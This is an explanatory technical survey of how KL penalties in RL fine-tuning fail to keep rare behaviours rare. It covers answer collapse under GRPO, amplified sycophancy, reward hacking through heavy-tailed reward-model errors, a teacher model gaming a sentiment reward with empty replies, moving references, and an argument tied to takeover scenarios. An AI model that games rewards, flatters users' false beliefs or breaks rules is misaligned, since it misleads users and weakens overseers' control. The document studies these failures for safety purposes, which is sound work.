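Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, studied a kind of training in which a per-token penalty did little to protect a few important tokens. They trained models on math problems without giving them the correct answers. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions, and in the standard version of the method a solution earned a reward if its final answer matched the most common one. Accuracy improved at first and then collapsed. The models eventually gave the same final answer to every problem in a batch, and even across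 batches. This earns full reward because all eight solutions to a problem agree.

During training, the KL divergence rose sharply on the answer tokens but much more slowly on the reasoning tokens.

Ye and colleagues explain this by the fact that the penalty adds up over every changed position, while the reward depends only on the answer. For instance, a shift of 0.1 nats on each of 1,000 reasoning tokens adds up to 100 nats, whereas making an answer certain when the reference gives it 1% of the time adds 4.6 nats. With their β of 0.005, the penalties are 0.5 and 0.023.

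A policy can reach a different answer by changing a few decisive tokens in its reasoning, and this often adds less to a whole-response KL penalty than overriding the conclusion. Suppose half of the reference policy's lines of reasoning lead to a certain answer 99.9% of the time, and the other half lead to it 0.1% of the time. Always choosing the favorable reasoning gives a KL divergence of about 0.7 nats from the reference. Leaving the reasoning alone and always writing that answer gives about 3.5 nats, because half the time the answer contradicts the reasoning. When that answer is rewarded, the optimal policy under a whole-response penalty therefore changes the reasoning as well, so that it still supports the answer.

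GRPO's token-level penalty removes this reason to keep the reasoning and the answer consistent. Once the model writes the rewarded answer whatever its reasoning, every line of reasoning has the same expected reward. The reward then no longer moves the reasoning away from the reference, and the penalty keeps it close. The model produces ordinary-looking reasoning followed by an answer that doesn't depend on it, which matches the pattern Ye and colleagues measured. They also point to a cause other than the penalty. All problems share the same network parameters, so making an answer more likely on one problem tends to make it more likely on the others.

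They fixed this by blocking training updates on the answer tokens, so that the model could earn more reward only by changing its reasoning. The divergence on the answer tokens then stayed low, and training remained stable for ten passes through the data. When they removed only the block, the collapse returned. Giving the answer tokens a quarter of the usual reward signal was also safe. With half the signal, accuracy gradually declined, and with three quarters, it collapsed quickly.

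## Do trained models follow the formula?

Checking a trained model against the optimal policy is hard because the formula requires β and the reward of every response. The β in a configuration file is often not the effective weight, since standardizing rewards or averaging the penalty over tokens changes it. If the reward depends only on whether a response is right or wrong, the model can be tested without knowing β.

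### One shift for every prompt

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt correctly with probability q, and a correct answer earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. Every correct response then has a reward gain of 1, so by the log-odds rule derived earlier, the optimal success probability p satisfies

log( p/(1−p) ) = log( q/(1−q) ) + 1/β

The shift 1/β doesn't depend on q, so hard and easy prompts should gain the same number of nats. At β = 0.5 the shift is 2 nats, which raises a success rate of 1% to 6.9%, 10% to 45%, and 90% to 98.5%.

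*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* solves the equation for β. A developer who wants 90% correct answers needs a β of 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. So a single β gives uneven success rates across a mixed set of prompts, even at the exact optimum. To test the formula, one can measure the success rate on many prompts before and after training and check whether the log-odds change by the same amount on each.

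### 398 image prompts

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, ran this test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, and on a public version of it trained with Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to image models. Training used a small KL penalty and a reward from GenEval, a benchmark whose software detects the objects in an image and checks their number, colors and positions.

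The test used 398 prompts in the benchmark's style that the model had not seen in training, with 32 images per prompt from each model. An image counted as correct if both a vision-language model and an object detector passed it. Bhatnagar averaged the change in log-odds across prompts, giving more weight to changes measured more precisely. The mean shift was 1.80 nats (95% interval 1.60 to 1.99), which multiplies the odds of a correct image by about six.

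The individual prompts disagreed strongly with that mean.

| Quantity | If every prompt had the same shift | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between prompts beyond sampling noise | 0% | 69% |
| Change in the gain per extra nat of starting log-odds | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| Accuracy of the trained model | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Original-model images needed to match one trained-model image | 4.5 | 7.2 |

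The second row means that prompts gained more where the original model was weak. Bhatnagar's estimation method produces a small negative slope even in simulated data with a constant shift, but the observed slope is about four times as steep. The last row assumes a perfect picker, which finds a correct image whenever there is one.

The accuracy figures are the weakest evidence in the table. In simulations with an exact constant shift, the same estimation method underpredicted accuracy by 1.7 points, so its bias accounts for part of the 6.5-point gap. Fitting the shift by maximum likelihood instead gives 2.35 nats and reproduces the 68.0% accuracy by construction. Neither method removes the disagreement between prompts.

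Much of that disagreement corresponds to differences in prompt type. In a separate check, people judged one image from each model for every prompt. On the 79 prompts that asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another, the share of correct images rose from 26.6% to 92.4%, a gain of 3.5 nats in log-odds. On the other 319, it rose from 65.8% to 75.9%, a gain of 0.5 nats. A single shift common to all prompts could hardly produce both figures, even though averaging over mixed prompts usually makes a shift look smaller than it is.

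The original model's weakness on some prompts can't be the whole explanation either. According to the automatic judges, the success rate after training rose from 9.9% to 16.1% on prompts asking for two counted groups of objects, and from 14.2% to 73.4% on prompts combining a color with a position.

Bhatnagar also had one model start an image and the other finish it, on 33 prompts with large gains. When the trained model took only the first 8 of 40 sampling steps, which set the image's coarse layout, 89% of the gain remained. Training seems to have taught the model a general skill of arranging objects, which helps on every prompt that needs it, whereas the formula treats each prompt separately.

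This result isn't a clean refutation of the formula. Bhatnagar gives three reasons: Flow-GRPO penalizes divergence at each sampling step rather than on the finished image, the training reward was a graded score rather than pass or fail, and training stopped before reaching an optimum. Bhatnagar therefore uses the formula only as a point of comparison and doesn't estimate β from the shift. Another reason is that the 398 prompts were new. The formula gives the optimum only for prompts in the training objective, so the test also measures how well the training generalized.

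The judges also distorted the results somewhat. In one hand-labelled sample, they recognized 90% of the trained model's correct images but only 78% of the original model's, which inflates the measured shift. Later checks compared the trained model's images with the best of 16 from the original model. In those checks, the detector's bias was much larger on prompts with colors, so it may also explain some of the variation between prompts.

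### Prompts that only the trained model solved

Bhatnagar gave both models up to 128 tries on the hard prompts. Both models solved 362 prompts, the trained model alone solved 20, and the original model alone solved 3. Bhatnagar then gave the original model 1,024 tries on each of the 20 prompts that only the trained model had solved, and it solved 10 of them. Eight of the 10 it still failed combined a position with unusual colors, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

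These counts are compatible with reweighting. Suppose the original model draws a correct image once in a thousand tries, which gives it a 12% chance of solving the prompt in 128 tries. If training multiplies the odds by six, that chance rises to 54%, so the same shift in odds on every prompt would be enough to produce some prompts that only the trained model solves. The counts would conflict with reweighting if the trained model often succeeded on prompts where the original model almost never did, even in many thousands of tries. The counts also can't show that training created an ability from nothing, because an image model gives every image some probability.

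These figures are also uncertain. With only 20 prompts, the 95% interval for the share of prompts that the original model can solve in 1,024 tries runs from 27% to 73%. People checked only the images that the automatic judges had passed, and the judges reject some correct images, so the original model may have solved more prompts. When the labellers agreed on stricter written rules for colors and counts, the totals became 20 and 5.

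### Which way behavior moves

A weaker test asks only whether behavior moves in the direction of the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the formula to models that agree with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that

E*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

where E* averages over the optimal policy, and E_ref and the covariance use the reference. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so this is a converted form.) The optimal policy agrees more often than the reference exactly when agreement and the weight exp(r/β) are positively correlated among the reference's responses.

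Because g is either 0 or 1, the change can also be written as

p(1−p) · (A₁ − A₀) / Z

Here p is the reference's rate of agreement, and A₁ and A₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over responses that agree and responses that don't. For the coding assistant, p = 1%, A₁ = 2.718 and A₀ = 1, so the change is 0.0099 × 1.718 / 1.0172 = 1.67 percentage points, which takes the rate from 1% to 2.67%, as before.

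Shapira and colleagues point to the factor p(1−p), the variance of the behavior under the reference. This factor is close to zero for a confident model that almost never agrees with a falsehood, and they conclude that the amplification effectively disappears. That is right when the reward gap is small compared with β. When the gap is large, A₁ can outweigh the small factor. For example, a gap of 10β raises the probability of a behavior from 0.1% to 95.7%.

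The group with the higher average reward gains probability when β is large, but when β is small, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can reverse this, as the single high-reward way of editing tests did in the earlier example.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a wrong hint, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 responses under instructions to endorse the mistake and 64 under instructions to correct it, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

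They then sampled N answers from a model to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. This procedure, called best-of-N, also reweights the original distribution and makes no response more than N times as likely. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and less often on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than it had been before reinforcement learning.

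These results support the predicted direction of the effect but don't test its size. Best-of-N has no β, and a single PPO checkpoint can't show how the effect changes with the penalty. The responses used to measure the reward gap were also generated with special instructions, so their rewards may differ from those of responses the model would give without those instructions.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that prevents the increase. If agreement has the larger average weight, subtracting β · log(A₁/A₀) from the reward of every agreeing response brings the optimal rate of agreement back to the reference rate. This amount equals the difference between the two groups' effective rewards. They didn't test the correction, which needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training might produce agreeing responses that the detector misses.

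### Does training promote unlikely tokens?

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng et al., 2026) compared language models token by token before and after reinforcement learning on math problems. The comparison used both models' next-token probabilities at every position in responses written by the trained model. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-32B trained with either DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows relatively large increases in a token's probability, or SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe based on GRPO.

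The original and trained models' predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of token positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Yet a few changed tokens accounted for the gain in accuracy. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model scored about 8%. Replacing an average of 38 of its tokens per response with the SimpleRL model's choices raised its score to 25%, matching that model. Replacing 29 of the SimpleRL model's tokens with the original's choices removed the gain.

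We would expect a sparse pattern from the soft values in the previous section, because a token that leaves the soft value unchanged keeps its reference probability. Other learning rules would produce the same pattern, so it is only weak evidence for the formula.

The positions with large changes matter most for rare actions. At each of these positions, Meng and colleagues looked up how probable the trained model's most likely token had been before training. About 5% of these tokens had started with a probability below 1% under DAPO, and almost none had under SimpleRL. About 30% had already been the original model's most likely token, and more than 80% under DAPO and 90% under SimpleRL had been among its top three.

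A KL penalty can't explain the DAPO result, because DAPO has none. Without a penalty, training should eventually make a better token the most likely one, however rare it was at the start. Something else kept the unlikely tokens unlikely, possibly the clipping rule in these algorithms, which stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the increase exceeds a set percentage per update. A limit of 20% allows a token at 50% to gain ten percentage points, but a token at 0.5% to gain only a tenth of a point. When Meng and colleagues compared limits of 20% and 28% on a smaller model, the looser limit promoted considerably more tokens that had started out very unlikely.

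As with multi-step plans, small changes to individual tokens can multiply into a large change in the whole response. The study therefore doesn't show that trained models only produce responses that were common before training.

### Learning what gets sampled

Reinforcement learning can directly reward only the actions that appear in its samples. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much this matters in a puzzle world where they controlled how rare an action was.

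In a typical game, a chest can be opened with a key or a hammer. The key usually works but fails by chance 20% of the time. In a few games, the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After the key fails twice, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million such games and varied how often the games showed a player switching at the right moment. They then applied GRPO, without a KL penalty by default.

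When players in the training games had switched in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When they had switched in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs did. Although an exact optimizer would have adopted switching, those runs reduced its probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

Of 210 runs, 53 learned the switch for all nine tested rules, 138 learned it for none and only 19 fell in between. The successful runs evidently learned a general strategy, "after the usual tool fails, try the other one". In one run the model never tried the hammer on a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. So an action can become common in a situation where it was never sampled, if training rewards a related action elsewhere.

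Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict from the starting model which runs would succeed. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so the model can learn the switch from a group only if at least one attempt switches and wins. The useful predictor is the expected number of such groups over the run. When that number was about 10, a run had a 10% chance of learning the switch. The chance rose to 50% at about 35 and 90% at about 80.

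The total number of attempts was a much weaker predictor of success. With 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded when the groups had 4 attempts, but only 1 of 10 when they had 256, because a second success in the same group adds little. With groups of 256, showing the same problems eight times raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to all 10. More training also made possible a switch that had seemed unachievable. At a frequency of 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs with four or eight times the usual budget succeeded, and the count had predicted 15.1.

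So if a violation doesn't spread during a small training run, a developer can't assume that it won't spread in one eight times as long. A strong KL penalty (β = 1) raised the number of successful groups needed by about half. But a run counted as successful if the probability of switching rose by more than five percentage points on most of the rules, so this result doesn't show how close those runs came to the penalized optimum. The models were also tiny, with at most 85 million parameters, and the threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle world and training recipe.

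### Equal rewards, unequal outcomes

The formula also predicts that two correct answers with the same reward keep their original ratio. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems with many correct solutions, such as coloring a graph. It used a program to tell the solutions apart and measured the chance that two correct answers to the same problem were different solutions. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained with three algorithms on five kinds of problem, this chance fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the Python tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way before training. After training with one of the algorithms, it did so for as few as 22.

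The earlier equation for training without a penalty explains the drift. If two correct answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and both earn A more than the average, their log-ratio changes at a rate of (p₁ − p₂) · A, so the more common answer increases its lead even though its reward is no higher. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that as a solution becomes rare, both its chance of being sampled and its expected effect on training approach zero. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back toward its reference value, but a weak penalty may act too slowly to matter within a run. GX-Chen and colleagues' random-number experiment showed the same kind of collapse with a penalty.

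### Models that can't represent the optimum

When a network can't represent the optimal policy, the best policy it can represent may be quite different. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example small enough to compute exactly. A model writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the reference produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't check whether the last token matches the first.

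At β = 0.1, the unrestricted optimum is correct 99.99% of the time and keeps all nine correct sequences in their original proportions, making each about 2.9 times as likely as before. The restricted model instead ended up writing the first token three times in a row in 97% of cases, which makes that sequence more than five times as likely. Its restriction still lets it be correct by repeating one token. A limited model can therefore increase the probability of one response much more than the formula does.

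Removing the restriction didn't fully solve the problem. A version that looked back two tokens could represent the optimum, but exact gradient ascent from the reference still collapsed when β was small. The reward had a strong effect early on, and the model concentrated on a few sequences before the penalty had much effect.

### A different penalty and a different fixed point

Software can also optimize an objective its developers didn't intend. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two common ways of estimating the KL divergence from sampled tokens. The simpler, K1, is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of each token. The other, K3, adds terms that reduce the noise. Both give the right divergence on average, but training uses the gradient, which depends on where the estimate enters the calculation.

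| Estimator | Where it enters | Gradient correct on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Subtracted from the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Added to the loss | No | Unstable |
| K3 | Subtracted from the reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Added to the loss | No | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty's average gradient is exactly zero, so the penalty adds only noise, whatever β the developer sets. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the option with the correct gradient also produced better models, both on math problems like those in training and on science questions.

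GRPO uses the last option, K3 in the loss. Its average gradient for a single token is

−Σ π(a) · ( π_ref(a)/π(a) ) · ∇log π(a) = −Σ π_ref(a) · ∇log π(a)

The factor π(a) cancels, which leaves an average over the reference's tokens. This average is the gradient of the forward KL, which restrains rare actions much less than the usual KL does when the policy makes only one choice.

GRPO's standardization of rewards changes the result as well. For a pass/fail reward the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), where p is the current success rate, so the gap between success and failure grows from 1 to 1/√(p(1−p)). According to a theorem by Youssef Mroueh that Bhatnagar cites, training with a KL penalty then converges to a success rate that solves

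log( p/(1−p) ) = log( q/(1−q) ) + a/√( p(1−p) + ε )

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and a equals 1/β if the penalty is the usual KL. The success rate appears on both sides because the size of the normalized reward depends on it. The table compares the results at β = 1, with each change made separately and ε ignored.

| Reference success rate | Usual KL, raw reward | Forward KL, raw reward | Usual KL, normalized reward |
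|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 10% | 14.6% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 31.6% | 45.3% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 70.7% | almost 100% |

Only the first column has a constant shift in log-odds. Both changes raise a success rate of 1% by more than the formula does. With normalized rewards, once the reference rate exceeds about 26%, the equation's only solution is a success rate near 100%. At β = 0.1 that limit falls to about two in a billion, so in principle almost any rewarded behavior would become nearly certain, though one that rare would never appear in the samples. Normalization also removes the scale of the reward, so a gain of 0.01 leads to the same fixed point as a gain of 1 if nothing else affects the reward.

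Bhatnagar fitted a in this equation to the image data. The equation did much worse than a common shift and predicted an accuracy of 49.9%, against the observed 68.0%. The theorem assumes a pass/fail reward, but Flow-GRPO's reward is graded. The theorem also describes where training converges, and this run may not have converged.

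## What can make a rare action common despite the penalty?

At β = 0.1, an action that the reference takes once in a million times needs a reward gain of 1.38 to reach even odds, and many rewards have a smaller range than that. Several things can reduce the required gain or let a policy make the action common without it, and the simplest is a small β.

### Penalties in published recipes

In *Abstention as an Action* (2026), Che, Yuan and colleagues put typical KL coefficients for training on human feedback between 0.001 and 0.05. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 0.001 for the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Other recipes fall outside that range. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, uses 0.1. *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of small reasoning models, uses 0.0001 with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

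*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) divides the KL coefficient by the scale of the reward to get a relative penalty. The table does the equivalent by giving each reward gain needed for even odds in the units that the recipe's coefficient applies to.

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Unit of reward | Threshold from 1% | Threshold from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReviewGuard* | 0.1 | GRPO advantage | 0.46 | 1.38 |
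| Typical range, upper end | 0.05 | points of the scoring rule | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Typical range, lower end | 0.001 | points of the scoring rule | 0.0046 | 0.014 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | standard deviation within a group | 0.0046 | 0.014 |
| *Through the Valley* | 0.0001 | standard deviation within a group | 0.00046 | 0.0014 |

If half of DeepSeek-R1's sampled answers to a question earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is 0.5. A one-in-a-million action then needs a raw reward gain of only 0.007 to become common. These thresholds are nominal, because standardized rewards and the choice of KL estimator both change the policy that training converges to, usually making the rare action more likely.

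With a β of 0.0001 on the raw reward, the optimal policy is close to a hard maximizer. Yudkowsky's robot pours extra water to raise its chance of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%. At this β, that gain of 0.0009 adds 9 nats to the action's log-odds, enough to raise its probability from 1% to 98.8%.

Other recipes drop the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with tools, sets the coefficient to zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and math problems, omits the penalty because the policy and a reference model didn't both fit in the memory of two GPUs. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four other works from 2025 that report better performance without the penalty. In the paper's own tests on math problems, a smaller β gave higher and more stable accuracy.

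*DeepTool* relies on clipping to keep the policy from moving too far. But clipping limits each update relative to the policy just before it, so the changes can compound. If every update raised a token's probability by the 20% that a common setting allows, that probability could rise from one in a million to one half in 72 updates.

Removing the penalty can also hurt learning. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), Kaddour trained small transformers on a task that rewarded only fully correct outputs. With sequences of seven tokens, GRPO had an error rate of 14.5% with its KL penalty and 66.6% without it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better.

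The same recipe also corrects the KL estimator that GRPO normally uses. It multiplies each sampled token's term by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. On average, this gives the gradient of the usual KL at each token instead of that of the forward KL. For a single choice, the threshold of a one-in-a-million action then rises from 2β to 13.8β. DeepSeek made the change to stabilize training, so the higher threshold is a side effect. It disappears in any domain where the developer sets β to zero.

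Even a penalty in the typical range may restrain a policy less than the formula predicts, because different prompts share the same network. Che and colleagues studied a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. At λ = 4.5, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 82%. On a question the model gets right 90% of the time, answering earns 0.45 on average, which at β = 0.05 should add 9 nats to the log-odds of answering. But losses on harder questions also pushed the model to abstain on easy ones. In their simulations, a model that began by answering about 88% of questions drifted toward answering none. Within ten training steps, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve.

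The penalty didn't stop this drift because the effects of both the penalty and the reward scale with p(1−p), which shrinks as answering becomes rare. Che and colleagues estimate that at β = 0.01, the two would balance at an answer rate of about 10⁻¹³. A forward KL penalty would keep the rate roughly proportional to β.

### A reference that moves

Suppose a developer trains in rounds and starts each one by making the current policy the new reference. If every round reaches its optimum, each multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds

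π_k(a) ∝ π_0(a) · exp( k · r(a)/β )

Repeated rounds of training can make a rare action common if each round penalizes divergence from the previous round's policy. After k rounds with the same reward and a penalty of β, the result is the optimal policy for one round with a penalty of β/k, so a reward gain of δ adds kδ/β to the action's log-odds. With δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, each round adds 0.1 nats, and an action that starts at one in a million reaches even odds after about 138 rounds.

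| Rounds completed | Probability of the action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 46 | 0.01% |
| 92 | 1% |
| 138 | 50% |
| 184 | 99% |

The action stays below 1% for the first half of this run. The divergence from the current reference wouldn't give much warning either, since it never exceeds about 0.00125 nats in any round. The divergence from the original policy is more useful to monitor, because it reaches 6.2 nats by the time the action is at even odds.

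DeepSeek reset its reference in this way when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version without any initial training on example responses. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which makes 26 rounds. If each round had reached its optimum, the nominal coefficient of 0.001 would have acted like one of about 0.00004 relative to the starting model. Four hundred steps may be too few to reach the optimum, but resets still weaken the pull toward the reference, because that pull grows as the policy moves away and each reset returns it to zero. *ReviewGuard*, by contrast, keeps its reference frozen throughout reinforcement learning.

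A reward difference accumulates over rounds only if it keeps the same sign. If an action earns 0.01 more in half the rounds and 0.01 less in the others, its log-odds end where they began. A small, steady bias in a reward model is therefore more dangerous under a moving reference than a larger error that varies from round to round.

Policy mirror descent moves the reference at every step. Xu, Lu and colleagues analyze this method in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026). Moonshot AI used a version of it to train its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. The exact update needs log Z, which is hard to estimate from a few samples, so the Kimi version uses the average reward divided by β instead.

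Xu and colleagues show that this shortcut amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty, whose weight adapts to the rewards. The added penalty makes a large difference when reward gains are large. Suppose an action has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and β = 0.1. One exact update raises the action's probability to 99.6%, while one Kimi-style update raises it to 26%. But the chi-squared penalty is also measured from the current policy, so a second Kimi-style update raises the probability to 95%.

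The shortcut offers almost no extra protection against small gains. When rewards differ by much less than β, the average reward is close to β · log Z, so the added penalty is nearly zero. In the example with a gain of 0.01, reaching even odds still takes about 138 rounds. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) bounds the shortcut's error. The bound is tiny when β is ten times the range of rewards, but far too large to be useful when β is a tenth of that range.

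Kaddour's method also reweights the current policy at each step, by the exponential of the standardized score. An action with a steady lead of 0.1 standard deviations would gain 0.1 nats per step, so it too would need about 138 steps to become common from a starting probability of one in a million. But the method reweights only the few responses it samples for each prompt. An action that rare would almost never be sampled, which would delay its rise far more than the penalty does.

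A developer can keep a moving reference and still limit total drift by adding a second penalty, with weight α, on divergence from the original model. The log-odds then stop rising once they are δ/α above their original value. With α = 0.01 and a gain of δ = 0.01, the log-odds rise by at most one nat, so the probability of the one-in-a-million action never exceeds about 2.7 in a million.

### Rewards with heavy tails

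The extra reward a rare action needs to become common grows with the logarithm of its rarity. If the rewards for some responses grow faster than that as the responses get rarer, the penalty can't keep them rare at any β.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso work out this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−cx) for every positive c. If the reward has such a distribution, Z, the average of exp(r/β), is infinite for every β, and the formula no longer gives an optimal policy.

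For example, suppose rewards under the reference policy are at least 1 and exceed any t ≥ 1 with probability 1/t³, so their average is 1.5. For a large t, a new policy can raise the probability of a reward above t from 1/t³ to 10/t and keep the relative probabilities of the other responses the same.

| Level t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Increase in average reward |
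|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 1.06 | about 15 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | about 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | about 15 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, a policy can have an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the reference as close to zero as one likes. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, such a policy may be no more useful than the reference.

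The overrated responses in the last row remain rare, but nothing in the objective prevents them from becoming common. For responses with rewards above 1,000, the threshold is only about 2.1 at β = 0.1.

With normally distributed rewards, the rarity of a reward x above the average grows roughly as exp(x²/2s²), where s is the standard deviation. The reward gain needed to offset that rarity is about βx²/(2s²), which exceeds x once x is greater than 2s²/β. For s = 1 and β = 0.1, this point is 20 above the average. The penalty therefore keeps the most extreme responses rare, but a reward error smaller than 20 could still be serious.

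Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and had the larger model score 16,000 texts generated by a chat model. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be more than 50 times the gain.

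These tests can't rule out extreme rewards on other sequences, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A model with a limited input length has a finite set of possible rewards, so Z is finite. But a reward of 1,000 can outweigh the penalty just as an infinite one can.

A bounded reward avoids the problem if its range is modest relative to β. A pass/fail reward, for example, can't overrate a response by more than 1. But Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting a reward can introduce other errors. A trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

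Light tails don't guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the error is independent of it. They also give an example where the error depends on the true value. The true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward's error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses whose true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. As selection for high reward gets stronger, the average true value of the selected responses approaches zero, because the highest rewards go to mediocre responses with large positive errors.

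### A reference that doesn't rule the action out

The thresholds depend on the reference probability in the specific situation, which can differ greatly from the overall average. Suppose a reference model breaks a rule only in one unusual kind of situation, which makes up a thousandth of its work, and does so 10% of the time there. Its overall rate is one in 10,000, which would give a threshold of 9.2β. But in the unusual situations the threshold is only 2.2β, and a gain of 3β raises the probability of breaking the rule to 69%.

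Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that unfamiliar situations are a general weakness of reference models trained to imitate people. Without data on a situation, such a model has no basis for ruling out an action that a person would never take there, so it should give the action some probability. Reinforcement learning can then increase that probability.

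The direction of the KL divergence matters here too. Training an imitator keeps the divergence of people's behavior from the imitator small. This mainly requires the imitator to give enough probability to what people do, and only weakly limits the probability it gives to what they never do. Suppose people never take some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

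Cohen and colleagues make the argument precise for an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favors those with short programs. One such explanation is that people behave as observed until some new event E happens, and then maximize reward. If E has never happened, this explanation fits the data as well as the one without the switch. Its program is Δ bits longer, because it also has to describe the event, the reward and a search for good plans.

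The imitator therefore gives the switch a weight of at least about 2^(−Δ). A policy that makes the switch has a divergence of at most about 0.69 nats for each bit of Δ, however long it maximizes reward afterward. If Δ were 100 bits, the divergence would be at most about 69 nats, and the total penalty over the agent's lifetime would be at most about 6.9 at β = 0.1 or 0.069 at β = 0.001. An agent that collects reward for years could easily gain more than that.

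More data would help very little. The switch requires an event that is both new and easy to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that such events run out extremely slowly as the data grows.

They tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a teacher and another played a student, and the teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the student's replies sounded. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because it either prevented learning or became negligible once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, so they instead gave the teacher a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

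With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more empty replies, so each one added little divergence. As in the five-step plan, the early steps make the later ones likely under the reference. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same behavior but only partly succeeded. When a second language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original teacher's to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

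Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations would feature such a silent teacher. If they are right, the 10-nat policy was further from human behavior than from Mixtral. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can exploit simple, nonhuman patterns in a language model. It doesn't test whether the highest-reward strategies are generally simple, as the proof requires, and an unresponsive teacher is very different from the takeover scenarios that motivate the theory. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

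One proposed remedy is a reference that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation gives it. These minimums can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of asking a person for help. Suppose three explanations give an action probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and zero. Their equal average is 0.7%, which reward could amplify, while the minimum is zero, which rules the action out. If the true description of human behavior is among the plausible explanations, a policy that stays close to this cautious reference stays at least as close to human behavior. Nobody yet knows how to compute this reference for a large model. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), a later paper on cautious agents, agrees that an agent in a fully general environment needs some outside guidance to be safe.

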